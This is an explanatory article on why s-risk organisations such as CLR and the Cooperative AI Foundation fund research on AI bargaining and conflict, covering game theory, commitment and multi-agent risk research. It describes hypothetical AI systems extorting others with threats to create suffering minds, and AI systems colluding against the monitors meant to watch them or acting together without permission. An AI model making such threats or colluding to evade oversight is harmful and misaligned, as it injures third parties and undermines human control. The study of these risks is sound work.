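# Funding of research on AI conflict and bargaining by organisations concerned with extreme suffering

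## Extreme suffering, AI conflict and the basic game theory

Since about 2018, a small group of organisations has funded research on how advanced AI systems might threaten one another, bargain and fight. Unusually among funders of AI research, they do this to prevent suffering on a vast scale, which they think clashes between powerful AI systems could cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that worked until 2020 under the names Effective Altruism Foundation and Foundational Research Institute, does its own research and makes grants to outsiders. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit funder, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and was called Polaris Ventures from 2022.

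In a hypothetical case of the kind these organisations fear, an AI system manages a fortune for people who care a great deal about the welfare of others, including digital minds (programs that can feel). A rival AI system threatens to create a million such minds and keep them in pain unless it gets a share of the fortune. The first system refuses, perhaps because paying once would invite further demands, and the rival carries out the threat. The rival has used computing power and gained nothing, the owners of the fortune have the outcome they most wanted to avoid, and a million minds with no part in the dispute are in pain.

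In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann sketches a similar case. An AI system controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want, so a system trying to extort it threatens to do whatever humans would hate most, such as killing people. The same kind of conflict can arise without AI or cruelty. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, in which Alice tells Bob that unless he leaves the local market she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements against his business. If Bob stays and Alice carries out her threat, she loses 100 dollars and he loses customers. Both would have been better off if Alice had done nothing. This is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement that was available.

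### What counts as an s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. This is its second definition. In December 2019, when CLR posted the preface to a research agenda on cooperation and conflict on the web forum LessWrong under its old name, it defined an s-risk as an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that had existed on Earth so far.

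A reader found the boundaries of that definition unclear and described a future in which humanity settles a great many planets and makes each one roughly a copy of Earth. With enough planets, the total suffering would far exceed everything in Earth's history, so the old wording would count this future as an s-risk, although the reader was not convinced that it was even unacceptable. The reply was that the organisation was already reconsidering its definition, and the new wording went up some time later. There is no good reason to think the reader's question prompted the change.

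The new test compares the suffering an event would add with the total suffering expected in the future. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 units of suffering. An event that would add 50 units is an s-risk, but one that would add a hundredth of a unit is not, even if that hundredth exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. The label therefore depends on the forecast. If the forecaster comes to expect 100,000 units from some unrelated source, the 50-unit event stops being an s-risk, even though the event itself hasn't changed. CLR limited this effect by adding a note that the expected total includes only suffering that present action can influence. Otherwise, a large amount of suffering that no one could influence would make every preventable disaster look trivial.

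S-risks overlap with existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but a person may care about one much more than the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a talk that Max Daniel gave in Boston in 2017, describes a universe three-quarters full of happiness and one-quarter full of suffering. On some moral views, humanity would have reached its full potential in that universe, even though an s-risk would have come true. Daniel also gave examples of work that helps with only one of the two problems. Disaster shelters make extinction less likely but do little to change what the future is like if people survive. A guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut itself down after 1,000 years would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would rule out suffering that lasts for ages.

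CLR lists three routes to an s-risk: malevolence, accident and conflict. Malevolence covers people or AI systems that want others to suffer, such as a sadistic dictator with powerful technology. Daniel thought this accounted for a tiny part of the danger. As an example of an accident, he suggested that the first sentient programs might have no way to communicate, so their makers could cause them pain without noticing. He also described an AI system with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, that runs simulations to help it plan without caring that the creatures in them can feel.

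He illustrated conflict with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man called Matt has to persuade uploaded human minds to work as household servants. When one of them, Greta, refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she sits through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt does this to make her obey and takes no pleasure in her pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has focused on conflict more than on any other route to extreme suffering, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) still lists reducing conflict between powerful AI systems as the main subject of its research.

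DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides the field differently, into incidental s-risks, which are side effects of some other aim, agential ones, which somebody causes on purpose, and natural ones, such as the suffering of wild animals on distant planets. In that scheme conflict belongs to the same class as sadism, since a party that carries out a threat does harm deliberately. But it is useful in practice to separate the two, because a sadist who causes suffering has got what he wanted, whereas the parties to a conflict usually end up with an outcome that all of them would have preferred to avoid, and research on bargaining can build on that shared interest.

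### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes such situations as games in which each player has a set of possible choices. Each combination of the players' choices gives every player a payoff, a number representing how much that player wants the resulting outcome. The payoff covers everything the player cares about, not only money. In the opening case, the million minds are not players, so their pain enters the analysis only because the steward's owners care about it, which is also why the rival chose it as a threat.

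The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* calls this a dominant strategy. Defecting is also Column's dominant strategy, so both defect and get 1 each.

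That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. It is the only one in the table, because in every other cell at least one player would gain by switching to defection. Moving from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Two countries are in this position if they both keep building weapons but would prefer that both disarm.

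Chicken is a closer model of threats. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve (yield) or keep going (dare).

| Chicken | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, neither choice is best regardless of what the other driver does. If the other driver yields, daring gives a payoff of 4 and yielding gives 3. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 1 and daring gives −10. There are two Nash equilibria in which the players make definite choices. Row dares and Column yields in one, and they do the reverse in the other. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they dare. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by daring.

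Any move out of the crash is a Pareto improvement, since every other cell is better for both drivers. Moves between those other cells are not Pareto improvements, because one driver always loses. For example, going from 4 and 1 to 3 each leaves the driver who had 4 worse off. The drivers agree that they should avoid the crash but disagree about which of the other outcomes to choose, and this is roughly what makes bargaining hard.

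The drivers may crash even if neither makes a mistake. Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each driver dares at random, on average one time in twelve. Against an opponent who does this, yielding and daring have the same average payoff, about 2.83, so neither driver has a reason to change. Both then dare in one game out of 144. A more likely cause of a crash is that each driver expects the equilibrium that suits them, so both dare.

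### Why a threat might be believed

Once the steward has refused, creating a million minds in pain would only leave the rival worse off, so the rival seems to have no reason to carry out its threat. A steward who sees this can safely refuse, and a rival who foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. This reasoning implies that perfectly rational parties who meet only once never carry out threats.

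The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 agenda treats credibility as a question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. The agenda gives several ways a threat can be credible. An agent that deals with others repeatedly can build a reputation for keeping its word. Another way is to be willing to punish others even at a loss to oneself, as people are in the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People typically reject unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. AI systems under human direction might acquire the same tendency, as might systems that learned to bargain by training alongside other agents.

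The remaining way is to make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out, for instance because whoever made it can no longer back down. In Chicken, Row can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where Column can see it. Column must now choose between 1 and −10, so Column yields and Row gets 4. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, each gets −10. The opening case can end the same way if the rival has committed to punishing a refusal and the steward has committed to refusing.

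Commitment can also do good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who could make a binding and checkable promise to cooperate as long as the other does would make it possible for both to get 3. AI systems may be able to inspect each other's workings, or to rewrite themselves so that they cannot break their promises. If so, both harmful and beneficial commitments could become much easier for them than they are for people. It is hard to tell from the theory alone whether that would be good on balance.

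### Three views on the money

This mathematics does not depend on a concern with suffering, because the analysis is the same whether the −10 stands for a bankrupt firm, a lost war or a million minds in pain. Two younger organisations work on this more general problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from CERR, supports research on how AI systems and their users can reach outcomes that are better for all parties. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University is a research group led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, counts work on cooperative AI as part of the effort against s-risks.

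People who put preventing extreme suffering first think this research should be a high priority because they see conflict as one of the most likely sources of an s-risk. Others would support it on ordinary safety grounds, since extortion and war between AI systems would destroy things that nearly everyone values. Sceptics think the effort would do more good elsewhere, above all in alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what their makers intend.

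All of these positions appear in the comments under the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the agenda made sense for someone who believes that s-risks far outweigh every other danger. The reviewer recommended other technical work for everyone else, because they considered an AI system with no regard for people both a more likely failure and an easier one to address through technical research. A second contributor to the newsletter disagreed and called the focus on cooperation useful in a wide range of scenarios and under most value systems. After another commenter also objected, the reviewer allowed that the agenda might matter a good deal for strategy, but still would not have advised people to work on it unless they gave s-risks that priority.

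Part of this disagreement is moral, about how much worse a future full of suffering would be than no future at all. Much of it is factual. Nobody knows how likely destructive conflict is compared with plain disregard for human beings, or whether AI systems clever enough to fight would also be clever enough to reach a settlement. It is also unclear whether success on alignment would leave conflict researchers with anything to do.

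The reader who had queried the definition of s-risk also asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to meaningfully different technical goals, and did not get that impression from the agenda's six headings. The writer who replied, in a personal capacity, said that the focus definitely changes which problems come first, but had tried to pick directions that matter especially for s-risks and are also valuable to people with other concerns. If CLR chose its topics that way, a list of them will not show how much difference the motive made. Judging that requires knowing what game theorists and other safety funders were leaving undone.

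## The case for funding conflict research to prevent extreme suffering

Much AI safety research concerns AI systems that are indifferent to people. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might take the land and power stations that people depend on, but it would gain nothing from their pain. Keeping people alive and miserable would take energy and material that it could turn into paperclips. People who mainly fear suffering on a vast scale therefore have less reason to fear such a system than those who mainly fear extinction.

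However, an attempt to give an AI system human values might nearly succeed and produce something worse than an indifferent system. Language models may also pick up human vices from the human writing they learn from. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now divides its work between cooperation failures and harmful tendencies in AI systems, such as spite and sadism, which suggests that it takes malice more seriously than Daniel did in 2017. But the argument for studying conflict requires only an indifferent system that has something to gain from a threat.

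### Why a threat is different

The rival that threatened to torment a million minds for a share of a fortune could be a paperclip system of this kind, which could make the threat without any interest in pain as long as its victim was horrified by it. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes threats against an AI system's practical objectives, such as its resources or its ability to keep its owner alive and comfortable, from threats against what the owner ultimately values. He thinks the second kind might be much worse. Destroying the fortune would cost its owners no more than the fortune, but the number of suffering minds a threatener could create is limited only by its computing power.

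Clifton also uses a small game to show how such a threat could end up being carried out. The target's payoff comes first in each cell, and threatening means committing to do the harm if the target refuses.

| Threat game | Threatener threatens | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in which both players make definite choices. In one, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse, so the threatener makes no threat. As in Chicken, the bad outcome, in which the target refuses and the threat is carried out, occurs when each player expects the equilibrium that suits it. With these payoffs, a threat can be worth making even if the target will probably refuse, because the chance of surrender only has to be above two in seven, or about 29 per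 cent. A threatener that correctly puts that chance at 30 per cent will make the threat, and seven times in ten it will end up doing the harm.

All this assumes that the threatener can bind itself to carrying out the threat, since otherwise the target could safely refuse. Clifton lists three abilities that may change this as AI advances: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and predicting what other agents will do. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a more concrete case. Two AI systems are disputing a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the demands add up to 120 per cent.

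Clifton points out that human law enforces useful commitments, such as trade contracts, but a blackmailer can't normally arrange to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat. AI systems might not face this restriction, but they lack the signs of anger that evolution gave people, which help make human threats believable. Openness between systems has mixed effects. A country that watches its neighbour closely may spot a doomsday device while it is being built, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

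From these premises CLR concluded in 2019 that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so a one per cent chance of 1,000 units counts the same as 10 units for certain. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more powerful. A threat unlikely to be carried out could therefore still add a great deal to the total. CLR cited the Cold War as its precedent, when nuclear threats endangered civilisation for decades. No comparable record exists for AI systems that threaten to create suffering, and CLR's use of "may" reflects that.

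The remaining premise is that few others work on the problem, so an extra researcher can take up important questions that would otherwise wait. In an appeal to donors for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described itself as one of the few organisations addressing s-risks directly. The appeal included a testimonial from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He wrote that "it's not like anybody else is even trying to do their job", though he also thought CLR put effort into obvious dead ends. Testimonials in fundraising appeals are weak evidence, although this one is more critical than most.

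Researchers had already studied threats in general. Clifton's references include Thomas Schelling on commitment in 1960, Daniel Ellsberg on blackmail in 1968, and a large later literature on why states go to war. CLR proposed applying this work to AI systems that can rewrite themselves, inspect one another and make threats no human blackmailer could.

### The 2019 agenda

Clifton's agenda set out that work in six parts. The preface appeared in December 2019, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published the full document in January 2020. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The web edition, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, draws on fields including game theory, decision theory, international relations, behavioural economics, machine learning and formal epistemology.

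CLR wrote mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics in relevant fields. It also wanted to be useful to people with other moral views and forecasts, so Clifton's introduction describes the problem as catastrophic failure of cooperation, a term that covers war, coercion and wasteful rivalry, and does not mention extreme suffering. A reader could work on any of the six parts without having heard of s-risks, but each part is also relevant to a step in the argument about suffering.

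| Part of the agenda | What the argument needs to know |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and governance | Whether several powerful AI systems will exist at once, and with what goals |
| Credibility | Whether they can make others believe their promises and threats |
| Peaceful bargaining strategies | How they could settle disputes without carrying out threats |
| Contemporary AI architectures | Whether today's learning systems offer ways to study and improve cooperation |
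| Humans in the loop | How people and the AI systems acting for them would handle threats |
| Foundations of rational agency | How agents with limited computing power should decide, and how their choices bear on agents they cannot affect |

Clifton doubts that a world with one dominant AI system would necessarily be safer. Such a system would have nobody to fight, but scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are most peaceful, and an attempt to concentrate AI in fewer hands could itself start an arms race. He also proposes case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to examine what people lose and gain by making threats, and how much those threats harm third parties. In the cases CLR fears most, nearly all the suffering falls on third parties.

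The part on bargaining starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since fighting is destructive and both sides should prefer some settlement. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might still fight: they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement, they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide the thing in dispute. Clifton sets aside the third reason with an example adapted from Robert Powell. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War then has an expected value of 40 for the stronger country and 20 for the weaker one. If they instead give the territory to the winner of a computer simulation they both trust, the expected values rise to 60 and 40.

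This works only if the loser honours the result and both sides agree on the odds, so trust and private information remain the main obstacles. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for cases where each side knows its own strength but not the other's. A settlement that always avoids war must give each side as much as it would expect from fighting if it were as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and either country, at its strongest, would expect to win 70 per cent of the time. Together they would demand 140, minus the damage they would avoid by not fighting, so a peaceful settlement exists only if war would do at least 20 worth of damage to each. Only damage to the parties themselves counts, so a conflict whose worst harm falls on outsiders can be dreadful without deterring the parties from fighting.

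Clifton suggests that agents could commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side also rejects a particular division of the prize. This works only if the other side finds that division acceptable, which it may not if it has a different idea of a fair bargain. He also discusses surrogate goals, which are extra goals given to an AI system so that threats can target them without causing harm.

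For present-day AI, the agenda outlines how two learning systems could agree on a joint measure of success, watch each other for cheating and punish it. The most severe punishment, which never ends once a system has cheated, can in theory sustain an agreement, but Clifton calls it extremely dangerous. The agenda also considers practical advice for people who oversee AI systems, perhaps as a manual. CLR was still developing material for one in 2022.

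Clifton warns in the agenda that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective and more common, and that some applications of formal models to Cold War strategy may have done more harm than good. The agenda therefore includes the dangers of this research as a topic to study. The warning matters more to a funder whose main concern is suffering, because a discovery that helped extortionists could increase the harm the funder is paying to prevent.

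### Cooperation across a large universe

CLR has also offered donors an argument from decision theory, which does not require them to give suffering priority. Clifton illustrates it with a game from Oesterheld, based on an example by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot confer. Each must reply C or D. Replying C adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, and replying D adds $5 to one's own. They learn from the letter that they were all chosen for their skill at reasoning about odd situations like this one.

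If everyone replies C, each person gets $38, and if everyone replies D, each gets $5. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends D, because no one's reply can affect the other nineteen and replying D always earns $5 more. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice is evidence of. A participant who chooses C after careful thought has some reason to expect that nineteen similar people facing the same problem chose it too. C then has the higher expected payoff if choosing it rather than D raises the estimated chance that each of the others replies C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 2,000 other players, the threshold would drop to an eighth of a percentage point.

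In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied reasoning about correlated decisions to distant civilisations, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). If the universe is vast, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do. We can't affect them, so any coordination with them would be acausal. But if we give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Oesterheld argued that all participants would do best to pursue the same goal, an impartially weighted sum of everyone's values.

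The ECL argument makes a war between AI systems look worse. Suppose one system wants to fill a galaxy with scientific knowledge and the other with art, and they wreck the galaxy fighting over it. Someone who cares only about knowledge would count half of what was at stake as lost, while someone whose adopted goal includes both would count all of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk concluded in its appeal to donors that, if the ECL argument is right, it becomes much more important for even aligned AI systems to cooperate well with agents whose values differ. Oesterheld also drew broader lessons, including support for moral pluralism and moral reflection.

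The steps in this argument are uncertain. Most versions of causal decision theory reject ECL. Clifton replies with a wager, which he credits to William MacAskill and colleagues. If evidence about distant agents does count, our choices matter far more than they otherwise would, so someone unsure which theory is right should lean towards the one with more at stake. It is also unclear what makes two agents similar enough for ECL to apply, and Clifton lists three possible definitions without choosing between them. Oesterheld claimed only weak evidence about what distant agents want, and there may be limits to how much anyone can learn by simulating them.

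The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and the concern with s-risks to favour overlapping but different kinds of cooperation research, so the two arguments support only some of the same work. In 2022 one CLR researcher worked mainly on what ECL implies for setting priorities. CLR's *Overview* of the subject states that ECL is not among its current research priorities, while its *Research* page still describes the 2020 agenda as influential, especially for its work on bargaining.

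### What the argument depends on

The ethical premises are that suffering in the far future matters now and that preventing it deserves priority over other ways of improving the future. CLR does not ask its donors to accept all of this. Its appeal suggested that they might support s-risk work because they care especially about suffering and also care about the long term, because they doubt that the future will be good enough to make preventing extinction the first priority, or because so few people in AI safety work on s-risks. A donor who thinks extinction and extreme suffering are about equally bad could give for the last reason alone.

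The other premises are empirical, and several must be true together. There must be more than one powerful AI system. At least one must act for people with altruistic values, which requires at least partial success with alignment. Another must be able to make a credible threat against those values, and some threats must fail, leading the threatener to carry them out. If capable AI systems always reached a settlement, extortion might still make some of them rich, but the minds they threatened to create would never exist. The case therefore depends most on the prediction that intelligent parties will sometimes fail to settle.

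Clifton wrote in 2020 that he was not confident AI systems would use peaceful bargaining methods by default. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably adopt changes to bargaining that leave every party better off, even without outside help. But he worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, might first make hasty commitments that rule those changes out. If he is right, the research would help mainly in futures where such commitments would otherwise be made. The value of making those futures slightly less likely depends on how bad one thinks the suffering in them would be.

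## The case for the same research on ordinary safety grounds

Clifton gives the example of two countries that could settle a territorial dispute by simulation instead of war. The example includes no suffering minds, but a donor who gives suffering no special weight can still want to spare both countries the damage. That donor can expect more chances to prevent such damage as companies and governments hand their disputes to AI systems. For this donor, conflict between AI systems is another way a powerful technology can hurt people, alongside accidents and misuse.

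This argument needs fewer premises than CLR's. It requires only that AI systems deal with one another on behalf of people whose interests differ, not that anyone builds minds that can suffer or that a threatener works out what its victim values most. But without astronomical suffering at stake, conflict has to compete with every other danger from AI for a safety funder's attention.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reasons

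The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is the main funder of this research on ordinary safety grounds. It supports work that will "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". CAIF uses "cooperative intelligence" to mean the skills needed to promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations, though it concedes that the concept needs more work. It uses "advanced AI" to cover today's best systems, those it expects in the next 10 to 20 years, and the people and organisations around them.

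CAIF judges possible research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance depends on whether a result would help anyone build more cooperative AI, so a result that is important within its own discipline may not qualify. Neglectedness depends on whether somebody else would probably do the work anyway. If several groups are already working on a problem, CAIF has little reason to fund another. Tractability is how likely the research is to make progress.

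CLR's appeal to donors also rested partly on the research being neglected. For CAIF, the test of neglect gets harder to pass as AI agents become a business, because a company that sells agents to many customers wants them to deal smoothly with one another and will pay for some of the research itself.

CAIF also shares Clifton's worry that the research could help the wrong people, and adds that an AI system that understands its partner well is better able to deceive it. Its answer, which it calls differential progress, is to prefer research on abilities that make people better off in a wide range of settings over research on abilities that are just as useful for manipulation. This preference is hard to apply to credible commitment, because it helps with both promises and threats.

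### The founding papers

Cooperative AI has its own founding documents. Allan Dafoe and co-authors published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, and Dafoe and five others published a comment in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI*, in 2021. They pointed out in the comment that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but understand little about them, and that self-driving cars were still novices at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. Rohin Shah, summarising the comment for the Alignment Newsletter, described it as a proposal to work on systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, whereas most research had gone into autonomous systems without a social setting. The University of Waterloo, where one of the co-authors teaches, said they wanted research on cooperative games, norms and the social tools that help people cooperate.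 The case for this research does not depend on concern about extortion.

CLR had published its agenda eleven months before the first of these papers, which is weak evidence that the agenda influenced them. Researchers held the first Cooperative AI workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, so the field had a name, a paper and a workshop before CAIF existed. Six people wrote the *Nature* comment, of whom four now sit on CAIF's board and a fifth is an adviser. The foundation may have begun with money from a funder worried about suffering, but most of its trustees had made a case for the field that does not depend on that worry.

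Outsiders have sometimes confused CLR and CAIF. A 2022 survey of AI safety groups, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described CLR as working on suffering risks through "foundational game theory research". Someone who worked at both organisations objected in a comment, asking the survey to make clearer that CAIF was not focused on suffering risks and had no formal tie to CLR beyond an overlap in staff. The commenter said that CAIF's founders and leaders were motivated by a variety of catastrophic risks from AI, and that most of its grants and staff time would probably go to machine learning, with game theory as one field among several. The survey's authors changed their entry.

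Although the commenter had an interest in how both employers looked, the description fits CAIF's published mission and most of its board. But the organisations still have people in common. Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda, is a trustee of CAIF and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by CAIF, is the fullest statement of the ordinary case. Clifton is the only one of its 44 authors affiliated with CLR. The others come mostly from universities, AI companies and safety organisations, and authorship did not commit any of them to every claim. The paper divides failures according to whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

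| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Yes | Two cars making way for an ambulance pull over to different sides and block it |
| **Conflict** | Partly opposed | Yes | Agents fishing in a shared lake take so much that the stock collapses |
| **Collusion** | The same or partly opposed | No | Pricing programs at rival petrol stations keep prices high |

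Hammond and colleagues tested the ambulance case. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as AI improves, because agents with the same goal can tell each other what they are about to do and have no reason to lie.

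Conflict is different because each agent may gain by misleading or outmanoeuvring the others, and greater ability could make the result worse. The paper defines conflict as any outcome between agents with partly opposed goals in which at least one could be made better off without making another worse off. This is slightly broader than bargaining failure and includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as war. In one study the paper cites, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models as managers of shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. The best model prevented the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another, Rivera and colleagues gave AI agents control of eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

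These results come from simulations with outdated models, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems would fail. There is, however, evidence of collusion from real markets. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. A funder with ordinary motives can therefore point to harm that has already happened, which CLR cannot yet do for the threats it fears most.

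The report's main message for people in AI safety is that alignment is not enough. Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, two systems may still fight when their owners want the same territory, just as two loyal armies might. The report accepts that AI could also settle human disputes by searching for compromises or monitoring agreements, but it compares advanced AI systems to adults, who can stop children fighting and still fight among themselves.

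Collusion complicates the case for cooperation. Several proposals for keeping AI safe use one system to watch or criticise another, and they fail if the two work together against the people in charge. Donors who mainly fear carried-out threats have reason to want AI systems that reach agreements easily, but systems that do so too easily with one another could worry donors who mainly fear losing control of AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) now takes account of both concerns. Its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), describes its mission as making sure that people can "understand and control the extent to which" AI systems cooperate. After several incidents in which groups of AI agents acted together without permission, Anderson (2026) warned in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, on CAIF's blog, against treating collusion as the only danger, since other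 kinds of training could produce conflict.

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues does cover threats, including AI systems that extort money from people by threatening to expose their secrets, or that hack another system to restrict what it can do. They recommend research on limiting agents' power to commit themselves, and on evidential reasoning between similar agents, which is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds. But only two of the 33 specific problems in their overview are about extortion. They also use the "welfare" of a group of agents to mean how far the agents achieve their objectives, which they distinguish from wellbeing.

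### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and three partners announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funding agency. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the fund. According to CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the fund offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious ones, over one or two years. The money is for research on systems in which different people or organisations control the agents.

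Google DeepMind explains in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it is funding this work because it expects millions of agents built by different organisations to negotiate and trade with one another soon, while most safety tests still examine one model at a time. The funders want realistic places to test groups of agents, such as virtual marketplaces, and a better understanding of how networks of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable. They also want ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do together. Their remaining priority is stress-testing the systems that agents will rely on for identity, reputation and commitment, which is the closest of the priorities to the part of Clifton's agenda on credibility.

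Applicants must also show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, a requirement much like CAIF's test of neglectedness. None of these reasons gives special weight to suffering. Funders with no s-risk mission have therefore agreed to pay for multi-agent safety research, as people who defended it on ordinary safety grounds would have predicted.

It is much less clear that these funders would have stayed out without the earlier money. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners list CAIF's 2025 report among three documents that inspired the call, and Clifton's agenda among the earlier works that all three build on. But the other two documents came from Google DeepMind and ARIA, the list of earlier works goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1986, and Schmidt Sciences already had programmes on trustworthy AI and on AI agents. Companies had also begun to deploy agents to work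 for customers, which would have given Google a reason to care regardless of what CAIF did. It seems more likely that CAIF influenced what the call covers than that there would have been no call without it.

The size of the fund is not decisive either. Its $10 million is two thirds of the commitment that set up CAIF, but the partners announced only the total, so some of it could come from CAIF's own funds.

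The funders' exclusions show more about the gap between the two motives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "toy systems", including repeated games with payoff tables and simple auctions, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic populations of AI agents with tools and lasting memory. It also excludes conceptual or philosophical work with no technical element or plausible route to use, and proposals to make individual agents more cooperative if they would be tested only on single agents or pairs.

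Much of CLR's 2020 agenda would have trouble meeting these rules. Researchers studying Clifton's threat game would have to show how a game with two players and four cells extends to a large network of agents. Most of the section on the foundations of rational agency would look too philosophical. Researchers with a method for teaching the steward and its rival to settle would have to show its effects on a wider system, although two parties are enough for the disaster CLR has in mind.

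The funders explain that they excluded some topics because those already have other channels, and others because they concern single agents or fall outside the call's technical focus. They also rule out AI that helps people negotiate with one another, although that is part of CAIF's own mission. A researcher who wanted to do theoretical work on extortion between two powerful AI systems would still have to look for money elsewhere, most likely from a funder with a particular reason to care about the subject.

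Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders promised decisions for the autumn. As of October the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed no awards on its blog, so it is not yet clear how much of the money will go to research on commitment and how much to test environments and monitoring.

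## The case for spending the effort elsewhere

A funder willing to pay for theoretical work on extortion between AI systems might do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Some sceptics think that other dangers from AI are bigger, or that AI systems will learn to settle disputes without help. Others fear that the research would help extortionists, and some would rather prevent extreme suffering in other ways.

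### Indifferent AI as the bigger danger

Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, reviewed CLR's agenda and thought it made sense mainly for people who put s-risks far above every other danger. He agreed with CLR that the problems in the agenda were neglected, and that conflict and carried-out threats seemed the most plausible routes to an s-risk.

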